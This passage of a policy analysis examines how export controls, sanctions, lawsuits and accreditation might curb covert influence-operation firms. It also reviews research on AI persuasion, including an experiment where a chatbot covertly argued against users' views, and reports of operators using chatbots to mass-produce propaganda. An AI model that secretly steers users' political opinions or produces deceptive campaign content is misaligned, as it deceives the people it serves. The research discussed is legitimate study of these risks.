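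| Firm and campaign | Government client | Invented identities | Hidden sponsor | Audience abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlackCore in Angola | Very likely | Yes | Yes | Abroad for the firm, at home for the client |
| BlackCore in France (probable) | Unknown | Yes | Yes | Yes for the firm, unknown for the client |
| GoLaxy in Hong Kong and Taiwan | Yes, on its own past client list | Described in leaked files | Described in leaked files | Yes for Taiwan; Beijing would say no for Hong Kong |
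| Clock Tower X in the United States | Yes | Borderline | No | Abroad for the client, at home for the firm |
| Ordinary consultancy advising a foreign president's campaign | Sometimes | No | Usually not | Yes |

The consultancy easily passes the test, since it doesn't invent identities and voters know whose campaign they are watching. Clock Tower X also passes, because it files its contracts and labels its websites. But it paid a company that texts Americans in the name of supposed "peace" organisations, which looks a lot like using an invented identity. An official would also have to decide whether a label at the foot of a page is enough.

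BlackCore is the kind of firm the test is meant to cover, but neither of its campaigns clearly meets all four conditions. The evidence of a government client is strongest for the Angolan campaign, but its audience was the client's own citizens. The client behind the French campaign is unknown. Export law's definition of "abroad", which is anywhere outside the exporter's country, could solve the Angolan problem. The French problem would need a larger change, such as requiring a licence for any paid campaign that uses invented identities and is aimed at another country. Prosecutors would then not have to identify the client, because running the campaign without a licence would be the offence. The rule would also cover private clients, including the Tunisian candidate whom Inkyfada suspected of benefiting from the Archimedes pages.

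The evidence on GoLaxy's work on Taiwan shows only data collection and advice. A licence would normally cover a sale, so a government would have to decide whether offering the system is enough to require one. In any case, the Chinese government would issue the licence, and it is the main customer. Licensing would be more promising in Israel, but the country's diaspora ministry reportedly hired STOIC for a secret campaign, which the ministry denies.

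Britain's National Security Act 2023 already contains part of such a definition. It makes foreign interference an offence, with a maximum sentence of 14 years. Misrepresentation, including about one's identity, can count if the person acts for a foreign power and intends to interfere with, for example, British politics. The offence isn't tied to any technology, so it won't go out of date when the tools change. Prosecutors would still need to prove the link to a foreign power, which investigators haven't found for the accounts that commented on Scottish politics.

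### The Entity List

The Commerce Department would not need a definition, because its broad test of national security or foreign policy would easily cover a covert campaign in an allied country.

The listing would probably do little damage, though. In *Disrupting Digital Authoritarians*, Papademetriou (2023) argues that governments should shrink the spyware market by stigmatising vendors and raising the price of their capital and technology. NSO Group was vulnerable to all of this because it had borrowed heavily and its lenders could sell the debt. No influence firm in the earlier cases is known to have borrowed on that scale. The technology these firms mainly need is accounts, phone numbers and language models. A subscription to an American chatbot is a service used over the internet, so under Fidler's account of the export rules, a listing might not even stop a firm from buying one.

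GoLaxy's case is also discouraging, because the Commerce Department put Sugon on the Entity List in June 2019, two years before Sugon bought a stake in GoLaxy.

A listing could still deter banks, partners and honest customers, but only if it names a company that people recognise. BlackCore dropped its name within weeks of the first press reports.

### Sanctions powers beyond Russia and beyond elections

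Blocking sanctions are the tool that governments have used on an influence firm, the Social Design Agency (SDA). Those sanctions depended on Russia's conduct, so they are a poor guide to what governments could do about a firm in Israel or China. The table lists the main powers that might apply.

| Power | Countries | Limits that matter for influence firms |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14024 (2021) | Russia | Covers work for the Russian government, including election interference in other countries |
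| US Executive Order 13848 (2018) | Any | Covers interference in US federal elections on behalf of a foreign government |
| US Executive Order 13694 (2015) | Any | Covers malicious cyber activity such as hacking and tampering with data |
| US Executive Order 13936 (2020) | Hong Kong | Covers undermining democratic processes or limiting free expression there |
| US Magnitsky programme | Any | Requires serious human rights abuse or corruption |
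| EU regime on Russian destabilisation (2024) | Russia | Covers information manipulation, but only Russian |
| EU cyber regime (2019) | Any | Covers attacks on information systems |
| EU human rights regime (2020) | Any | Covers violations of free expression if widespread, systematic or otherwise of serious concern |
| British human rights regime (2020) | Any | Covers only the rights to life and to freedom from torture and slavery |
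| French asset freeze for foreign interference (2024) | Any | Requires an act for a foreign power against the nation's fundamental interests |

The United States has a sanctions power over election interference that is not limited to Russia. The Treasury used it in December 2024 against an Iranian organisation and a Russian one. But it covers only elections for US federal office, so it would not apply to interference in France, Scotland or New York's mayoral race. For GoLaxy, the order on Hong Kong looks like the best fit. If officials believed GoLaxy's files, the order would allow sanctions over the accounts the company "corrected" through fake profiles.

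The Magnitsky sanctions that Fidler recommends for spyware are harder to use against influence firms. A spyware vendor can help police find and arrest someone, but a false post rarely leads to anything as serious. Officials could make the case for sanctions if a campaign helped a government jail a dissident. The programme also covers corruption, so they could use it if an official paid an influence firm with stolen public funds.

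The French asset freeze comes closest to fitting BlackCore. Parliament created it in July 2024 by extending a power to freeze terrorists' assets, and its definition of interference expressly includes spreading false information. Ministers can use it without the agreement of the other 26 EU members, which EU sanctions require. But it has the same gap as the British offence, because Viginum could not say who had ordered the smears or whether any foreign state was involved.

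Governments could create new sanctions powers fairly quickly. British ministers can set up a sanctions regime by regulation under a 2018 act, which lists promoting democracy among the permitted purposes. A US president would have to declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad, which would be hard to justify over a mayoral race in Toulouse. Under any of these powers, governments would need names to put on the list. They could easily list Tal Hanan of Team Jorge, but the Citizen Lab found no such name for BlackCore.

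### The exemption for informational materials

US sanctions law also protects published work. Congress passed the Berman Amendment in 1988, after officials had used trade embargoes to seize foreign publications, and broadened it in 1994. The amendment bars the president from using the emergency powers law behind most US sanctions to block, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of information and informational materials in any format.

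OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office, reads the exemption narrowly. In its view, the exemption covers existing works but not commissioning, substantially changing or marketing a work. An American magazine may therefore reprint a finished article by SDA, but an American freelancer who writes an article to order for SDA breaks the law, as does an agency that sells SDA a promotional campaign. This is a fairly sensible line for influence firms, whose business is paid production and distribution.

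Courts may read the exemption for informational materials more broadly than the Treasury does. In 2020 two federal judges stopped the Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok, partly because the app carries such materials and the restrictions would have blocked them indirectly. A sanctioned firm could argue that denying it web hosting has the same effect. No court appears to have ruled on that argument in a case involving an influence firm.

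The First Amendment sets a further limit. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, so BlackCore itself could not bring a claim. But Americans have a right to receive foreign propaganda. In 1965 the Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver "communist political propaganda". The Court has also protected anonymous leaflets, and in 2012 it refused to treat false statements as unprotected merely because they are false.

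A law against misleading political posts would therefore probably fail in the United States. A law against taking a foreign government's money to secretly run fake accounts would have a better chance, because it targets paid deception rather than opinion, but how much better is unsettled. In January 2025, the Supreme Court upheld the law forcing TikTok's sale because of the danger to users' data, and did not decide whether the fear of covert manipulation would have been enough.

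Europe gives governments more room to restrict media. The EU banned the Russian state broadcasters RT and Sputnik in March 2022, and its General Court upheld the ban on RT's French channel that July. These sanctions stop the content itself, which makes them more effective but also more dangerous if a government uses them against its critics.

### Who could sue

WhatsApp beat NSO Group because NSO had used WhatsApp's servers and accepted its terms of service. Influence firms also open accounts and accept terms, so platforms have a similar claim for breach of contract. Meta has brought such cases. In 2019 it sued four Chinese companies over the sale of fake accounts, likes and followers. In 2023 it sued the surveillance company Voyager Labs, alleging that it had used more than 38,000 fake accounts to collect data on more than 600,000 people. The terms also send most disputes to courts in California,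 so a platform avoids the argument over jurisdiction that has delayed the Salvadoran journalists' case.

The hacking claim is much weaker. The Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that people exceed their authorised access to a computer when they enter areas closed to them, not when they misuse areas open to them. A fake account that comments under a politician's post is using an area open to any user. Without the hacking claim, a platform probably could not win punitive damages, since California does not allow them for breach of contract. It could still ask for an order barring the firm from its services, but might struggle to enforce it, as WhatsApp did.

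News outlets whose websites SDA cloned can sue over their trademarks. They can also use a cheaper, compulsory dispute procedure that covers .com and many other domain names. An outlet that shows the registrant acted in bad faith can have a copied address transferred without finding out who registered it, but the operator can then buy another.

The people smeared by a campaign have the best moral claim. Unlike a spyware victim, Sébastien Delogu could see the rape accusation against him and keep copies. But French press law gives a person only three months to start a defamation case, and Viginum published its full report on June 11, four months after the operators registered the blog that carried the accusation. A candidate can file a complaint against an unknown person to keep the deadline from passing, but must do so during an election. France's 2018 law on false information lets a judge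 order its removal within 48 hours, but as passed it covered national and European elections, not municipal ones.

A candidate who sued in France could seek evidence that Viginum could not. US federal courts can order companies in the United States to provide evidence for a case abroad, so the candidate could ask for the login and payment records that Meta or Cloudflare holds on the operators. Judges would weigh the request against the protection of anonymous speakers, and the records might lead only to a shell company. But payment records are among the few things that could connect a campaign to a client.

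Lubin (2023), in *Regulating Commercial Spyware*, objects that lawsuits and sanctions come only after the harm, and only if somebody discovers it. The delay matters more in an election than in most spyware cases, because the vote will be over by then. Voters could not make up for this by suing, since a person who merely read a false post would struggle to show a court that it injured them personally.

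### Whether governments would bind themselves

Executive Order 14093 gave the American government some influence over spyware vendors because they wanted its business. The government could similarly refuse contracts to any influence firm that has secretly targeted Americans or an ally's election. This might matter to some firms, since BBS had sought work from Malaysia's communications regulator and marketing businesses such as LKM could want public contracts too. It would not affect a firm that relies on secret foreign clients.

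Congress already routinely forbids American agencies to spend money on unauthorised propaganda within the United States, but this restriction does not apply abroad. Congress's auditors treat material that hides the government's authorship as a breach. In 2015 they found that the Environmental Protection Agency had broken the rule with a social media campaign.

The United States has used the same methods abroad as the firms it might want to control. Reuters reported in June 2024 that the American military had run fake accounts in the Philippines during the pandemic to discredit China's Covid vaccine. General Dynamics IT, a contractor on the campaign, later won a $493 million contract for further secret influence work. Some analysts want the United States to do more of this. *Channeling Augustus*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, looks at AI agents for offensive information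 operations and says the United States is at the start of a new chapter in political propaganda.

A complete ban on purchases is therefore unlikely, but governments might accept a narrower one. The spyware order excluded only risky vendors and left agencies free to build their own tools. A similar rule for influence firms would allow the Pentagon's own operations but exclude contractors that also work against allies. This would be hypocritical, but the spyware order was somewhat hypocritical too, and it still gave vendors a reason to behave better.

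### How much persuasion there is to control

Controls on speech, or on things close to it, should be proportionate to the harm. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that AI could do serious harm. Its four experiments, with 6,923 people, compared AI models with ordinary people, professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions. The AI moved opinions on British policy questions 4.6 points further than the debaters did on a 100-point scale, and it raised more than three times as much for charity as the canvassers.

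The AI's advantage came from the length and speed of its replies, which averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. A debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters they had coached. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how much people changed their views, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. This is worrying because influence firms have no reason to be accurate.

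Five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The people in the experiments were also paid volunteers whose conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, whereas a comment that an influence firm leaves under a politician's post gets a few seconds of attention.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 registered voters a chatbot to use in daily life. For some, the chatbot covertly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. After eight weeks, the covert arguments had moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single openly persuasive conversation. On a yes-or-no version of one question, the shifts were about 1 and 21 percentage points, and the 1-point shift could be due to chance.

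The chatbot rarely had a chance to make its argument. Four in ten people in the secret group never heard it, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. People who gave it more chances heard more arguments, but their views didn't shift further. The group also noticed something, since they rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

The study covered a topic on which opinions should be easy to move, so a heated election would probably show a smaller effect. But the researchers also told the chatbot to be restrained, and a less scrupulous operator would push harder. The test fits an AI company better than an influence firm, because an influence firm does not control the chatbot people use. The powerful version was a long exchange of personal messages, and its nearest commercial match is SparkFire's texting for Clock Tower X. That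 work appears in public filings, so a control aimed only at secret campaigns would miss it.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found in experiments with 19,145 people that current models persuade better than standard campaign advertisements. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, reports an estimate that, including the cost of reaching people, AI persuades a voter for $48 to $75, compared with $100 for traditional methods. That is cheaper, but not dramatically so, and Simon thinks the hard part is getting people's attention. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if superhuman persuasion worked outside the laboratory, campaigns and intelligence agencies would already be using it, and finds no sign that it works there.

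Studies of real influence operations mostly find that AI increases output. In *Cheap Tricks*, a report from the network analysis company Graphika, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) concluded that AI had made campaigns faster and larger, but that the expected gain in quality was doubtful. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied a Russian-linked site that published more after it adopted AI, and readers found the new articles about as persuasive as the old ones. DiResta's October review gives similar examples, such as a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova who used Claude to produce articles in bulk.

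But persuasion may be the wrong thing to measure. Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren of Clemson University tracked 11 invented stories about President Zelensky's luxury purchases, all from the Russian operation Storm-1516. In *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026), they say that each story made up, on average, about 8% of the conversation about him on X in the following week. They could measure this because, for example, almost nobody had mentioned Zelensky and Cartier together before. Linvill argues that politicians may react to what people seem to be talking about, even if nobody has changed their mind.

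That figure includes people who were mocking or correcting the stories, and it covers one platform. Storm-1516 also paid influencers with real audiences, which most of the fake accounts in the earlier cases lacked. The finding still suggests that a ban on inauthentic accounts would miss one of the more effective methods. Chatbots may be another such method. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* describes how Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated false claims from a Russian-linked video about James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas, in the last weeks of the 2026 campaign.

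On this evidence, emergency powers over what people may publish would be disproportionate. But punishing paid deception can be justified even when its effects are small. A law against impersonating a children's charity to accuse a candidate of assault is justified even if no one reacts to the posts, as happened with Piquemal, because the victim has a claim whatever the result of the election.

### Accreditation and other proposals

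Lubin's proposed accreditation system for spyware is the most developed plan that could be copied for influence firms. Governments and vendors would sign a binding agreement. A board with members from companies, governments and civil society would admit firms, check whether they comply and hear appeals. In each country, an official with security clearance would take complaints. Lubin rejects a moratorium on spyware because he fears, as the Atlantic Council researchers do, that police would demand built-in access to encrypted messages instead.

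Lubin takes the idea from the private security industry, which adopted an international code after a series of abuses by armed contractors. The American and British governments and the United Nations made membership a condition of some contracts. He admits that the code is weak on enforcement. Membership peaked at 115 companies and had dropped to 66 by December 2021.

The plan would work poorly for influence firms. A private security company can show an inspector its guards and its rules, but an influence firm that showed a board its client list and fake accounts would have nothing left to sell. Honest public relations agencies could join and might gain from it if large clients insisted on membership. Lubin's argument against a ban is also much weaker for influence firms. Police have a plausible need to read a suspect's messages, but the public has no comparable need for a private firm to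 invent a rape victim or a news outlet. In that respect, governments could be stricter with influence firms than with spyware vendors.

The Regulatory Review's article proposes that Congress regulate coordinated fake accounts as an infrastructure problem instead of leaving them to platforms' moderators. It supports labels for automated accounts, more transparency from platforms and warnings to voters before elections. American election regulators have authority over candidates and their agents but not over private firms that run personas from abroad. The article's model is the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to assess risks such as information manipulation every year and to give approved researchers access to data. Such rules would help with attribution, which most of the tools above depend on. Labels would help less, because a firm that hides its client will not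 disclose that its accounts are automated.

The Trump administration is moving the other way. In January 2026 the Justice Department set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. According to the article, the task force's targets include laws that require bots to identify themselves. Two months later the White House advised against creating any new federal rulemaking body for AI. Axios reported in 2025 that the government was cutting back its efforts to expose influence campaigns.

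Some officials object on principle. *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again* (DiResta, 2026) describes how Sarah Rogers, the under secretary of state for public diplomacy, released documents from the State Department's former Global Engagement Center, which had worked against foreign propaganda. Rogers said they showed "censorship-by-proxy" during the 2020 election. DiResta says they show no such thing, and the influencer who received them called them "nothingburgers". DiResta helped run the research project that Rogers was accusing, so she is not a neutral judge.

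The objection still raises a reasonable worry, because a government that can punish "influence" will decide what counts. Maka Angola has the same fear about Angola's new law. In December 2025, the US State Department imposed visa bans on Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner, and four people from groups that track online hate and disinformation, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor. The visa power was much like the one officials had used on spyware executives, but here they used it against people who campaign for tighter rules. A power that required proof of fake identities and secret payment would be harder to misuse this way, as none of the five had hidden who they were.

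Thomas Rid, who studied SDA's files, told Lawfare's podcast that there is a "weird constructivist feedback loop", in which collective fear of influence operations helps explain why so many contractors are in the business. If he is right, a new sanctions regime announced as a defence of democracy could help firms like SDA find clients. Prosecuting a named firm for fraud or impersonation would give it much less to boast about.
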